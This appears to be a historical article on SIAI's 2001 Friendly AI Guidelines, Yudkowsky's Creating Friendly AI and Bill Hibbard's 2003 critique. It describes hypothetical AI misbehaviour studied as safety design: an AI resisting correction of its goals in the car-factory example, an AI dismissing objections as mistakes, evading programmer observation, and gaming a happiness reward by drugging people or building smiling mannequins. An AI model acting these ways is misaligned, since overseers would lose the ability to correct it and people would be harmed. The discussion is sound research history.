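# The 2001 SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI and Their Design Recommendations

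## How the Guidelines came to be written, 2000 to June 2001

The SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI were a short web document of design recommendations for anyone building an advanced artificial intelligence. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), an American nonprofit, published them in June 2001. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's research fellow, explained the reasoning behind them in a book-length text from the same month, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), or CFAI. In the preface, he described the Guidelines as SIAI's recommendations for developing Friendly AI, including features that developers might soon need "to ensure forward compatibility".

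SIAI was less than a year old at the time. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky incorporated it on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology. On its tax forms, the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so it meant to build such an AI as well as advise others. It relied on individual donations. In January 2013 it changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

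### Friendly AI, goals and takeoff

Yudkowsky capitalised "Friendly" to mark a technical sense. He used "Friendly AI" to mean the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition covers every system at or above that level, including those far beyond human ability. This rules out any safeguard that depends on the AI remaining unintelligent or believing something false, because such a safeguard fails once the AI becomes more intelligent or learns the truth. The term refers to outward behaviour and leaves the internal design open, so a Friendly AI need not have a copy of the human instinct for friendship.

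Yudkowsky used "volition-based Friendliness" as a working account of good behaviour. Under it, an AI should cause no involuntary pain, death or alteration, and should try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings. He thought this was the smaller part of the job. Getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly was a problem of content, getting it to learn what is Friendly was a problem of acquisition, and getting it to want to learn was a problem of structure. He thought only the problem of structure was unique to Friendly AI.

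In the architecture Yudkowsky proposed, an AI pursues a supergoal for its own sake and a subgoal only because it predicts that the subgoal will serve another goal. CFAI gives the example of someone who dips a dry sponge in a bucket of water to make it wet. The dipping has no value of its own, so it becomes pointless if the bucket turns out to be empty. A subgoal is desirable only as long as the chain of predictions linking it to the supergoal holds. Friendliness is the only top-level supergoal, and even self-improvement is a subgoal, worth pursuing only as long as it helps the AI to be Friendly.

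Self-improvement mattered because SIAI expected the first powerful AI to be a "seed AI", a system built to understand its own design and repeatedly improve it. Yudkowsky thought the most likely outcome was a "hard takeoff", in which such a system becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours, and he recommended designing for one whatever its probability. He compared this to planning a toll bridge, where an engineer assumes half the expected traffic when forecasting revenue but ten times the expected traffic, mostly in fifteen-ton trucks, when calculating the load. Similarly, a cautious forecaster would assume that AI improves over months or years, needs human cooperation and can be unplugged, while a cautious designer should assume that it improves in hours, controls its own nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) and leaves no chance for a second try. The designer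 should also assume that the programmers have made fundamental philosophical errors, which is why so much of CFAI concerns an AI's ability to repair mistakes in its own goals.

### From a subpaper to a draft

In a November 2000 mailing-list message, *Re: AI safeguards*, Yudkowsky (2000) admitted that he "used to be somewhat cavalier" about this problem, mostly because he had assumed by default that morality was objective. On that assumption, one could hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover morality unaided. He had since dropped the assumption and was trying to put the whole question in terms of cause and effect.

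By then he had been writing for two months. In September he had set aside "Coding a Transhuman AI", his long paper on how to build an AI, to write what he called a "small subpaper". The subpaper grew from 187 kilobytes in January 2001 to 363 in February and 744 in early April. Yudkowsky released it for comment on 18 April, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001). It was then more than twice as long as the rest of the parent paper.

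Yudkowsky was also arguing with at least one of the people he hoped to influence. Ben Goertzel, chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, seemed to expect a Friendly AI that would grow more intelligent slowly and work within the human economy. In *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, a message from the autumn of 2000, Yudkowsky hoped either to persuade Goertzel that a very rapid rise in intelligence was more likely or to get him to agree that overdesigning for one made sense. The second aim was much less demanding, because a developer could accept SIAI's precautions without sharing its forecast. Goertzel later supplied a line of praise for the front of CFAI.

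The April text was version 0.9, and Yudkowsky said it was not the official launch. Yudkowsky's *"Friendly AI" now open for commentary*, a notice on the website of the nanotechnology nonprofit Foresight Institute, gave mid-June as the tentative launch date. Some items from that April nevertheless used the word "guidelines". For example, the journalist Declan McCullagh circulated an exchange with Yudkowsky under the heading *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines* (McCullagh and Yudkowsky, 2001). The group had released the long draft, and the short document called the Guidelines came out two months later.

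### First reactions

*Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh, 2001) covered the draft in Wired the day after its release. McCullagh asked AI researchers for their opinion and found little interest. One, whom he described as well known but did not name, answered, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor at the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, was not worried about friendliness. He thought building a reasonably intelligent system was so hard that the friendliness problem would be "relatively easy to solve" by comparison.

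SIAI partly agreed. Yudkowsky predicted that even an all-out project would spend at least ten times fewer programmer-hours on Friendliness than on the rest of the AI. They disagreed about when to do the work. Halevy's remark suggests that researchers can take up friendliness once they have an intelligent system. SIAI answered two weeks after the Wired article in a short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), which compares the problem to the Y2K bug. Storing years as four digits takes very little work if a programmer thinks of it at the start, but a great deal if the program is already in use. An unsuitable goal system might likewise become entrenched in a simple AI that later grew into a general one. Yudkowsky also argued that more computing power would make AI easier to build but would not make a theory of Friendliness any easier to find, so delay would widen the gap. Both the low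 estimate of effort and the warning about delay came from theory, since nobody had a system to test them on.

SIAI was more vulnerable to the demand for running code. Yudkowsky had told McCullagh that SIAI possessed "something that could be readily implemented by any fairly advanced AI project". That is a strong claim for a design that nobody had implemented, and it could apply to very few projects. SIAI wrote in its own introduction that it knew of only one current project advanced enough to begin on "the first baby steps toward Friendliness". Yudkowsky answered the article in an exasperated reply, which he and McCullagh made public with cuts. SIAI had no code, he wrote, and said so everywhere. It was begging for the money to start writing some, and it had to show potential donors something in the meantime. (SIAI had begun accepting donations only on 8 April, after receiving tax-exempt status.)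 This was a fair explanation of why there was no program, but it gave outsiders no way to tell whether the design would work.

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that the article was about him and contained almost nothing about the actual proposals. McCullagh reported his age (21), his SAT score and his decision to skip high school and college. He also quoted an essay in which Yudkowsky sided with the Singularity, the point at which technological progress becomes unpredictable, over humanity if it came to a choice. Yudkowsky wished that McCullagh had at least mentioned "probabilistic supergoals", which might have made readers who knew cognitive science want to hear more. He thought it would have helped to include even one sentence explaining that Friendliness is what the AI wants to do, not something imposed on it.

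*What is Friendly AI?* explains the omitted idea simply, using the example of a car factory. Suppose an AI has the absolute supergoal of painting cars green, and the management decides on red. The AI predicts that it would paint cars red if its supergoal changed. That outcome is worse by its present goal, so it resists the change. It resists any attempt to make its goals open to revision for the same reason. Now suppose the AI holds "paint cars green" as a probable hypothesis, which it believes because the programmers said so. A correction from the programmers is then new evidence about what the goal should be, so the AI has a reason to accept it. The AI doesn't need to know in advance that the management might want red, but someone has to build in the uncertainty before the AI is able to resist.

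### The Foresight model

According to the Wired article, Yudkowsky also told McCullagh that he wanted SIAI's guidelines eventually to become the equivalent of the Foresight Institute's guidelines on nanotechnology. He was a Senior Associate of the institute, and its chairman, K. Eric Drexler, wrote a line of praise for CFAI.

The Foresight guidelines on nanotechnology grew out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The first public version appeared on 14 June 2000 with a press release, Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), which put the full development of nanotechnology decades away. The guidelines offered a pattern for SIAI, which also wanted to write rules for a technology before anyone had it. The Foresight Institute worried most about replicators, machines able to copy themselves. It asked developers to ensure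 that no artificial replicator could copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment, and it discouraged evolution within self-replicating manufacturing systems. Under the more specific rules, a device that carried its own blueprint should encrypt it so that any copying error would scramble the whole blueprint. Replicating systems should generate audit trails, and designers should consider making devices depend on a fuel not found in nature or giving them a termination date.

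Adoption was to be voluntary at first, with some pressure to comply. Developers who certified their compliance might get cheaper insurance, and only those who had agreed to use the guidelines should, where possible, receive the means of molecular manufacturing. Jim Von Ehr, head of the nanotechnology company Zyvex, wanted funding agencies, even military ones, to require a pledge of adherence. The drafters were encouraged by the American rules on recombinant DNA, under which privately funded laboratories continued to submit their research plans for review without being required to. They expected their own guidelines to eventually become specific enough to be enforced by law, with inspections and penalties.

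For AI guidelines to play the same part, developers would have to adopt them before any law required it, and others would have to be able to tell who had done so. Yudkowsky saw that the second condition would be hard to meet. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a replicator's blueprint is encrypted. Checking whether an AI project uses a given goal architecture is harder but possible. But he saw no way to verify that the programmers had avoided rationalising when they told the AI what was good, or that the AI and its makers still shared a common purpose. He compared the attempt to a law requiring modular code, under which programmers who do not understand modularity would write code that only looks modular.

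He therefore disagreed with Foresight about what guidelines should lead to. He did not want CFAI passed into law, and he expected any regulation Congress adopted to be unworkable, something like a requirement for "nonoverridable Asimov Laws", named after the fixed rules that govern the robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction. He was no keener on a review board of eminent scientists, since it could help only if a leading project understood the problem less well than the board did. He preferred informal pressure from people able to judge how well a project was doing. A list of design features could help them but could not replace their judgment.

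SIAI was badly placed to apply informal pressure. Foresight could at least imagine insurers, funders and suppliers turning away a developer that refused to sign, and it had a company's public support. SIAI controlled no technology that other projects needed, had no money to give them and could point to only one project that was ready to start. Webmind, where Goertzel worked, was in trouble that same April, and McCullagh reported that it might shut its system down. SIAI therefore had to rely on persuasion, and CFAI states that SIAI's policy was to run its own Friendly AI project and "evangelize" the others.

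### Publication in June 2001

On 18 May Yudkowsky split "Coding a Transhuman AI" in two. The part on how to build an AI became *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, and the Friendliness part became *Creating Friendly AI*. He made further corrections and additions in early June, which brought the text to 909 kilobytes, and launched version 1.0 on 15 June.

Timelines dates the Guidelines to 14 June, a year to the day after Foresight's announcement, but CFAI's version history gives 15 June as the release date for both CFAI and the Guidelines. That week, SIAI's website offered three treatments of the same ideas. CFAI gave the full argument, a page called "Features of Friendly AI" summarized its main design features, and the Guidelines turned those features into recommendations.

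## What the Guidelines recommended, June 2001

SIAI first published the Guidelines in the Friendly AI section of its website and later moved them to its publications pages. They now survive mainly in web archives. MIRI's PDF edition of CFAI links to copies of the Guidelines and "Features of Friendly AI" archived on 22 July 2011. SIAI did not maintain these early texts carefully. In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a forum thread from about ten years after CFAI appeared, a reader complained that the book had many dead links, and another participant said that Yudkowsky had condemned, deleted or refused to release much of his work, including short introductions on SIAI's site.

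Some of the original wording also survives in a critique by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), the version he sent to two mailing lists, quotes phrases from recommendations 3, 4, 5 and 7, which were in the third section of the Guidelines. The web version, *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), adds part of a sentence from recommendation 5. Yudkowsky replied within hours and did not dispute the quotations.

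The sentence fragment gives the subject of recommendation 5, and the other phrases match three more features of CFAI. Hibbard quoted nothing from the remaining recommendations, so their subjects and positions in the table below are inferred from CFAI. The total of eight is also inferred from CFAI, because the highest recommendation number Hibbard gives is 7.

| No. | Subject | Failure it guards against | Words that Hibbard quotes |
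|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Friendliness as the top goal | A useful subgoal becomes an end in itself | None |
| 2 | Cleanly causal goal system | The AI pursues a subgoal that no longer serves its purpose | None |
| 3 | Probabilistic supergoals | The AI resists correction of its goals | "changes to supergoal content" |
| 4 | Sources of Friendliness | The AI copies its programmers' conclusions, errors included | "valid", "good" |
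| 5 | Causal validity semantics | A mistake in the AI's construction becomes permanent | "programmers' intentions" |
| 6 | Injunctions | The AI checks too little and misses a rare disaster | None |
| 7 | The AI's model of its own fallibility | The AI trusts reasoning that is itself faulty | "mistaken" |
| 8 | Controlled ascent | The AI improves faster than its programmers can teach it | None |

### The top goal and what follows from it

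The programmers' only reason for wanting a young AI to concentrate on improving itself before it tries to help the people around it is that a more powerful Friendly AI could later do more good. Yudkowsky recommended giving the AI that reason. He called the quicker method, making self-improvement a second supergoal with more weight than Friendliness, an incorrect "hack". An AI that knows the reason will still spend most of its effort on self-improvement or, if it is a commercial product, on its users' tasks. But it would stop improving itself if that no longer served Friendliness, whereas an AI with two supergoals would continue. In the recommended design, Friendliness never has to overrule another goal, because a plan looks desirable to the AI only if it leads to Friendliness.

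Yudkowsky called a goal system "cleanly causal" if it contains only supergoals, beliefs and decisions. In such a system, a subgoal is a belief about which events lead to which. To find the desirability of a possible world, the AI multiplies each supergoal's desirability by the degree to which the world fulfils that supergoal, then adds up the results. The desirability of an action is the average desirability of all the worlds it might produce, weighted by their probabilities. Subgoals do not appear in the formula, but a real AI needs them because it lacks the computing power to work out every consequence of every action.

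CFAI shows the benefit with an AI that wants to make a loud noise. It observes a thunderstorm through a camera and a microphone and learns that noise follows flashes of light. It can make its own flashes with a computer monitor. Yudkowsky supposes that the AI is 80% confident that flashes cause noise and that, if they do, it expects a flash to produce noise 95% of the time. It flashes the monitor and hears nothing. Its confidence falls to about 17%, then to about 1% after a second failure. At that point, the chance of a noise no longer outweighs the small downside of another flash. An AI whose desires spread by association would instead come to want flashes for their own sake and keep making them, whether or not any noise followed.

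Yudkowsky concluded that a clean goal system makes an AI more intelligent as well as safer. He claimed that such a system could do everything an associative system could and would never run more than 1% slower. He offered these claims "as a challenge", without a proof or a test. The thunderstorm example supports the more modest point that an AI should drop a subgoal when that subgoal stops working.

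SIAI needed developers to adopt clean Friendliness first. Yudkowsky called it a "necessary beginning" because he could not see how to add the other features to a goal system that lacked it. If programmers could not explain well how some behaviour served Friendliness, he still wanted them to enter a bare assertion that it eventually would. He admitted that this would mostly improve forward compatibility and future safety, with little benefit to the AI of the day.

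### Programmers as evidence

A young AI knows too little to work out most of its own subgoals, so the programmers supply them through statements that Yudkowsky called affirmations. The AI treats each one as evidence. In CFAI's example, an AI thinks there is a 10% chance that curiosity leads to discoveries. It expects the programmers to tell it so 90% of the time if this is true, and once in 10,000 times if it is false. Hearing the statement raises its confidence from 10% to 99.9%, mainly because it expects false statements to be so rare.

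The programmers therefore have to be honest, even about their doubts. If one in five of the statements they label 99% certain turns out to be wrong, the AI will learn to read "99%" as "80%". Exaggerating a warning so that the AI takes it seriously would weaken every later warning. Yudkowsky also acknowledged a circularity, since the AI's initial belief that the programmers are reliable comes from the programmers. The AI can get some independent evidence by checking their record. But if it starts out convinced that their statements are worthless, their reassurances need not change its mind.

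Probabilistic supergoals extend this treatment from the means to the end. In the car factory example, the AI could accept a change from green to red because it held its goal as a hypothesis. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI is 90% confident that an action is Friendly, but a programmer objects to it. This programmer objects to 5% of Friendly actions and 95% of unFriendly ones. Of 1,000 actions held at 90% confidence, 900 would be Friendly, and the programmer would object to 45 of them. The programmer would also object to 95 of the 100 unFriendly actions. Only 45 of the 140 objections concern Friendly actions, so the AI's confidence should fall to about 32%. If a second programmer with the same record objects independently, it should fall to about 2%.

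An AI that treats its present goal as correct by definition would remain at 90%. It defines Friendliness by that goal, so it would take the programmer's objection only as evidence that the programmer disagrees. Someone could still correct its factual beliefs, for example by showing that the action would injure a bystander, but could not convince it that its goal was wrong. MIRI later took up the question of whether uncertainty keeps an AI correctable once it knows more than its programmers.

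### Where the programmers' judgments come from

SIAI wanted an AI to acquire the sources of its programmers' judgments as well as learn to predict their objections, because an AI that only learned to predict objections would also learn the programmers' prejudices. In CFAI, Yudkowsky tells programmers to build into the AI whatever in their own minds produced a wish, rather than the wish itself. He wanted an AI to understand Friendliness from the inside, as people understand their own decisions. Someone who decides to cross the street does not worry about misinterpreting that as a decision to pave it over. The AI was to be modelled on an idealised altruistic human, because the actual programmers would have faults.

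Yudkowsky explained the process more fully on a mailing list in June 2002. He wrote that CFAI was meant to answer the question "How can you make sure that it doesn't matter who the programmers are?" At first the AI would borrow the programmers' decisions and ask them when it was unsure. Then it would model the thoughts behind those decisions. Much of what it found would be specific to one person, but some elements, such as the pleasure of helping someone, might be common to all humans.

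The AI could then experiment on its model, for example by replacing a programmer's level of altruism with a typical or maximal level and working out what moral philosophy would result. If the programmers recognised the result as a stronger and more altruistic version of their own philosophy, the AI might tentatively conclude that their statements had been moral because they were altruistic. It would then begin to work back from its makers to humanity in general. The programmers would also gain a reason to trust its judgment over theirs.

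The method depends on people sharing enough of the machinery behind their moral judgments. When a list member asked for evidence, Yudkowsky pointed to John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who argue that complex functional adaptations almost always occur throughout a species. Their argument is a reason to expect shared emotions, but a weaker reason to expect that people who reasoned from those emotions for long enough would reach the same morality. Yudkowsky allowed that they might not. If there were many equally good moralities and no central one, he thought the AI should probably pick a typical one, regardless of its programmers' own moral views.

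### Errors in the AI's construction

Causal validity semantics was SIAI's answer to a mistake by the programmers that horrifies them but that the AI cannot recognise by the standards they gave it. Recommendation 5, as Hibbard quotes it, requires the AI to "model the causal process that led to the AI's creation". His quotation stops mid-sentence, but CFAI gives the purpose, which is for the AI to examine the causes that produced its goals and discount those that came from error. An incorrectly built AI could then reply, as Yudkowsky later put it, "Hey, you should have built me this way." He dated the idea to 2000. SIAI's announcement of the April 2001 draft listed a feature called "causal rewrite semantics", apparently an earlier name for causal validity semantics.

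A typing error shows how this differs from counting objections. Suppose the programmer in the earlier illustration was reviewing a list of actions and typed 11 when they meant to reject number 17. The AI's confidence in action 11 falls to 32%, and then the AI learns of the mistake. The programmer would have made the same mistake whether or not action 11 was Friendly, so the objection contains no information about that action, and the AI's confidence should return to 90%. The AI should now apply the objection to action 17.

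The same reasoning applies to the AI's goals. If a programmer made a mistake in describing Friendliness, an AI with causal validity semantics would try to work out what the programmer had meant to write, instead of protecting the mistake along with everything else in its goal system. Yudkowsky applied the idea to his own advice too, writing that if he was wrong to prefer clean goal systems, causal validity semantics would provide "an escape hatch".

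An AI could also use causal validity semantics to dismiss any unwelcome objection as a mistake. To prevent this, the AI needs a sound way to tell a mistake from a considered judgment. Hibbard complained that the Guidelines left such terms undefined.

### Safeguards inside the AI

An AI with the right goal can still do harm if it does not think far enough ahead. Yudkowsky gives the example of dropping a refrigerator out of a third-storey window. The AI may know that falling heavy objects injure people, but if it checks this action no more carefully than it would check opening a bottle of Coke, it will not notice who is on the sidewalk. Humans recognise at once that some actions need more care, but an AI with limited computing power has to learn which ones do.

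An injunction is a rule for cases in which the AI's own check might fail. The AI follows it without recalculating each time whether breaking it would serve its goals. One of CFAI's examples is to avoid obscuration, meaning anything that interferes with the programmers' observation of the AI. The AI follows an injunction because it believes the rule, very rarely, prevents an enormous harm, so the injunction does not need to be a separate supergoal.

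Yudkowsky thought an AI could keep following such a rule even after doing so many times with no visible benefit, and he used a calculation about curiosity to show how. Suppose the programmers tell the AI, with 98% confidence, that curiosity produces a very large benefit about once in a thousand tries. The AI would need 947 failures in a row before its confidence fell to 95%, and 6,086 before it fell to 10%. It persists because the programmers told it in advance to expect failures. The parallel with injunctions is imperfect, since an AI can see that curiosity has produced nothing but usually cannot see the disaster that a rule has prevented. The AI would therefore have to depend even more on what the programmers had told it.

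He did not want the AI to depend on such aids forever. It should eventually understand each one well enough to reinvent it if someone deleted it. Until then, the programmers might have to intervene often, even over errors that were easy to reverse.

Recommendation 7, from which Hibbard quotes only the word "mistaken", appears to concern faults in the AI's own reasoning. An AI that checks itself with a faulty mind may well conclude that it is fine. According to CFAI, the AI should therefore help build safeguards against itself. For instance, stray radiation might flip a bit in its memory and turn it into something it would now regard as unFriendly. Since the present AI wants to prevent this as much as the programmers do, it has no reason to treat their precautions as hostile.

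In June 2002, Yudkowsky wrote an imaginary conversation in which a programmer teaches an AI named Aileen to doubt itself. Accepting that any of its beliefs might be false gives Aileen little reason to side with the programmers. The programmer then points out that if Aileen gives way and the programmers are wrong, they can probably repair the damage, but if it refuses and they are right, the damage may be permanent. As long as Aileen is less intelligent than a human, it should also assume that it is more likely than the programmers to be wrong when they disagree.

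This gives the AI a reason to defer to the programmers, but only up to a point. Aileen works out that if the programmers contradict their own earlier advice on how to recognise mistakes just to get its agreement, they are probably the ones who are wrong. The programmer agrees, but adds that an inexperienced AI should still take the programmers' horror as a sign that something is missing from its design. The AI should eventually outgrow this rule, though somewhat later than it might think. Yudkowsky also suggested testing a copy of the AI on secure hardware until it failed, then teaching the AI whatever would have helped it notice the failure.

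He warned that anyone who actually had such a conversation would be "in a hell of a lot of trouble". An AI able to follow it would already be far ahead of its moral education. Controlled ascent was meant for this situation. It temporarily delays self-improvement so that the programmers can catch up. It becomes relevant only when an AI can improve itself quickly, but programmers who expect a hard takeoff have to prepare for it.

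Yudkowsky discussed the choice in 2002 under the name "cooperative ascent". An AI might reach the point of rapid self-improvement while still much less intelligent than a human. It could then proceed in step with the programmers, talking to them and checking its judgment against theirs, or it could race ahead with an outline of Friendliness and fill in the content once it was intelligent enough. He thought both options were risky. He wanted a young AI to practise filling in such outlines so that the programmers could see how much help it would need. For an AI that reaches this point at a very early stage, CFAI suggests leaving explanations in ordinary language with a note saying "In case of Singularity, break glass."

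The AI would have to choose the delay itself, since designers were to assume that they could not simply unplug it. An AI that wanted self-improvement only for the sake of Friendliness, and knew that its idea of Friendliness might be wrong, could see a reason to wait and ask first, while one that wanted self-improvement for its own sake would have none.

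## Criticism and defence, 2003 to 2012

Bill Hibbard, whose critique preserves parts of the Guidelines, was a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who set out his own plan for safe AI in the book *Super-Intelligent Machines*. On 9 May 2003 he argued that SIAI's work ignored politics, left its key terms undefined, described Friendliness in a way that only a superintelligence could work out, and relied on an incomplete model of intelligence. Yudkowsky answered all four objections shortly after midnight, and the argument continued for three weeks.

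### Regulation

Hibbard first criticised CFAI's section on regulation, which he cites as 4.2.1 (6.2.1 in MIRI's PDF). Yudkowsky thought a safeguard already existed, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to handle Friendliness well. He expected regulators to do worse. People who think of safety as restraining a hostile machine would see most of CFAI's features as loopholes, since an AI that can revise its goals sounds more dangerous than one with unbreakable rules. He also thought that official backing for any one theory, including his own, would slow its improvement.

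Yudkowsky opposed a ban on AI because he thought it was impossible. The computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in 2000 that "we" relinquish dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky answered that humanity was not united enough to do so. He argued that even if most governments banned AI, computing power would keep growing until noncompliant states, then smaller factions and finally a lone hacker could build one. Meanwhile, he expected the ban to drive research out of public view and give the lead to groups less likely to care about Friendliness.

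Yudkowsky also thought that people compare large risks badly. They might prefer a policy with a 5% chance of avoiding all risk and a 95% chance of running a 90% risk to one that certainly runs a 20% risk. The first policy is more than four times as dangerous. He recommended "selective support", which meant choosing the technology that should come first and trying to speed it up. Even a small group could do some good this way, whereas a ban needs enough political power to enforce it. (MIRI later came to support a halt.)

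Hibbard did not think the researchers' talent or goodwill would protect anyone, because they would not own the machines. The most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, not $5,000. Corporations would build them for profit, and governments would build them for political and military power. These organisations could hire the researchers, or buy or seize their results. Hibbard wanted a broad public movement to push governments into regulating AI, with an agency to monitor projects and enforce the rules.

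Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong danger to worry about. Few people want to destroy the world, he wrote, and "the problem is people doing it by accident." A company that tried to build an AI to serve its profits would not understand AI well enough to get what it asked for. People fighting over an AI's values were therefore "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values would also know how to give it values representative of humanity.

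This last point shows that a skilled team could represent humanity fairly, but not that it would choose to. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone capable of learning the art would use it for something "so small and mean". That is a guess about character, and Hibbard's complaint was that SIAI trusted individuals' good intentions. On the risk that researchers would sell their work, Yudkowsky replied that SIAI was a nonprofit and that he was "not for sale at any price", but he could answer only for himself.

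Much of the remaining disagreement came from different forecasts. Yudkowsky listed and rejected six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making, including that everyone's AI would improve at roughly the same rate and that government workers could tell from a design whether it was safe. But he added that he might treat an AI's effects as ordinary politics if the AI was incapable of rapid self-improvement. Hibbard replied that he had never called safe AI easy, and that people already expected government workers to regulate nuclear power.

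Two weeks later, Goertzel said the main division was between people who expected a hard takeoff and those who expected a soft one, in which AI arrives gradually. Hibbard responded that he thought real machine intelligence was decades away and that its rapid rise would come years or decades after that, giving governments time to act. He accepted that regulation would come too late if the rise was too fast for governments to react. He also agreed with Yudkowsky that a ban was technically impossible, and he thought that regulating the AI research of 2003 would be counterproductive. Hibbard and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed more about what governments should do after a breakthrough than about what they should do at the time.

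### Terms without standards

Hibbard objected that he had found no rigorous standard for "valid", "good", "mistaken" or "programmers' intentions" in the Guidelines or in the longer texts behind them. "Yes, I know," Yudkowsky answered. "CFAI is confessedly incomplete." He said that a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory information and computations the AI knew how to perform. He agreed that the lack of such a theory was alarming, but said that nobody should expect to find one in a small set of guidelines.

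Yudkowsky went further in his reply on regulation. He wrote that he could not at present produce guidelines that would make an AI project safe unless its researchers understood the subject deeply enough to have written the same guidelines from scratch. This was a severe limit on a document meant for other developers. Researchers who could have written the Guidelines themselves might use them as a checklist, but anyone else could follow every recommendation and still build an unsafe AI. His statement is also hard to reconcile with his 2001 claim to McCullagh that any fairly advanced project could readily implement SIAI's design.

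Hibbard feared that wealthy organisations would exploit the gap by defining the terms to suit themselves. Yudkowsky answered that the Guidelines were never meant to make programmers do anything against their will, and that nobody could force an unwilling project to create a Friendly AI. This deals with the loophole, since an unenforced rule does not have to prevent evasion. But it does not help a willing developer, who still needs to know what "valid" means. Yudkowsky himself said that the scary possibility was someone getting the definitions wrong.

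Durant Schoon, another participant in the discussion, defended the approach by arguing that an AI that understood why its values were good could reconstruct them if something corrupted them, unlike an AI with values "carved in stone". Hibbard replied that values can only come from other values, because an AI needs a standard for calling a reason good. He added that recommendation 1, which he identified as "Friendliness-topped goal system", set a supergoal without saying what it was.

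CFAI in effect accepts that an AI needs values to start from. Yudkowsky would have liked a morality that could persuade a mind with no goals, but he did not rely on finding one. In his design, the AI would begin with principles taken from its programmers and use the whole set to judge each part. Hibbard wanted the starting values to be simple and exact, whereas Yudkowsky wanted them to be rich enough for the AI to notice a bad one.

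### A definition only a superintelligence could apply

Hibbard's third objection concerned a section of CFAI called "The Actual Definition of Friendliness" (3.4.4 in Hibbard's numbering, 5.6.3 in the PDF). In it, Yudkowsky divides the human mind into three layers. The "panhuman" layer consists of the complex adaptations that nearly all people share. The "Gaussian" layer consists of traits that vary in degree along a bell curve, such as the strength of an emotion. The "personality" layer contains each person's own beliefs and ideas. In Yudkowsky's view, a Friendly AI should base its morality on the first two layers and use nothing from its programmers' personalities.

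To do this, the AI would combine the panhuman layers of everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky expected selfish preferences to largely cancel out, because each person's selfishness favours someone different, and altruistic preferences to reinforce one another. He compared the two to scattered light and a laser. If 95% of humanity thought an even split of the Solar System was fair, the other 5%, who each wanted all of it, would not affect the result.

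Hibbard argued that an AI would have to know most humans very well before it could do any of this. Until then, he said, its programmers would decide what it learned, and their employers could decide for them. Yudkowsky answered that a young AI should not be acting in the real world, but that if it had to, it might as well do what the programmer said, perhaps with a veto of its own. He conceded that the theory would remain unfinished until it specified how to teach the AI.

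Hibbard slightly overstated the gap, because CFAI does give a young AI volition-based Friendliness as a provisional standard. That standard is not rigorous in Hibbard's sense, and Yudkowsky did not mention it in his reply. He instead left the programmers in charge during the AI's infancy, which was what worried Hibbard if they worked for a corporation. Hibbard agreed that young AIs should have limited access to the world, but noted that the AI CFAI described would need access to large numbers of people to learn what they had in common.

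### Reasoning and learning

The fourth exchange began with a misunderstanding about Bayesian reasoning, which means revising probabilities in light of evidence, as the AI in CFAI's thunderstorm example does. Hibbard argued that intelligence needs this, along with sensory experience and reinforcement learning, in which a mind learns from rewards and penalties which behaviour to repeat. Yudkowsky responded as if Hibbard had claimed to discover a non-Bayesian form of reasoning, and compared it to a perpetual motion machine. Hibbard protested that he had never said "Non-Bayesian".

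In his other, more relevant answer, Yudkowsky claimed that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning, and cited a section of CFAI. Hibbard replied that the section described one Bayesian mechanism for reinforcement but did not show that reinforcement emerges from reasoning. He added that learning came before reasoning in the evolution of brains. Neither man's argument settles what an artificial mind needs. Hibbard's original charge was partly misplaced, since CFAI treats experience as the raw material for new concepts.

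More interestingly, Hibbard claimed that SIAI had put parts of intelligence into its theory of safety. He quoted more of recommendation 5, under which the AI should model the process that created it, then use its "existing cognitive complexity (or programmer assistance)" to judge which factors in that process were valid. He thought any sufficiently intelligent mind would model and judge its own origins anyway.

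Intelligence may well bring the ability to do the modelling, but it does not guarantee the right judgment. An AI could fully understand that a typing error had produced its goal and still keep the goal, because the error was fortunate by that goal's standard. Recommendation 5 was meant to prevent this, so it was not redundant. But it depended on the term "valid", which Yudkowsky had just admitted he could not define.

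### Hibbard's draft regulation

Yudkowsky then issued a challenge that he said no previous advocate of regulation had met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. Hibbard produced a draft on 29 May, warning that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement. It required any machine that learned and could perform at least 10^15 operations per second, a threshold he guessed at, to have "human happiness" as its only initial reinforcement value. Human behaviour experts would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and its output would serve as the reward.

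Under the strict version of Hibbard's enforcement scheme, only a government project could build such machines, with exemptions for harmless applications. Powerful chips would detect when someone was using them in large clusters and stop working without an inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers, and treaties would set up an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. A looser version would license outside projects, place inspectors in their design teams and require the designers to prove compliance. Hibbard admitted that the scheme could fail, for instance if someone achieved human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second.

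Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy the goal by drugging people or by making "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. He argued that the design would appear to work until the AI had the power to replace humans. Hibbard answered that an intelligent AI would learn what makes people happy in the long term, including family, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but would never think of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

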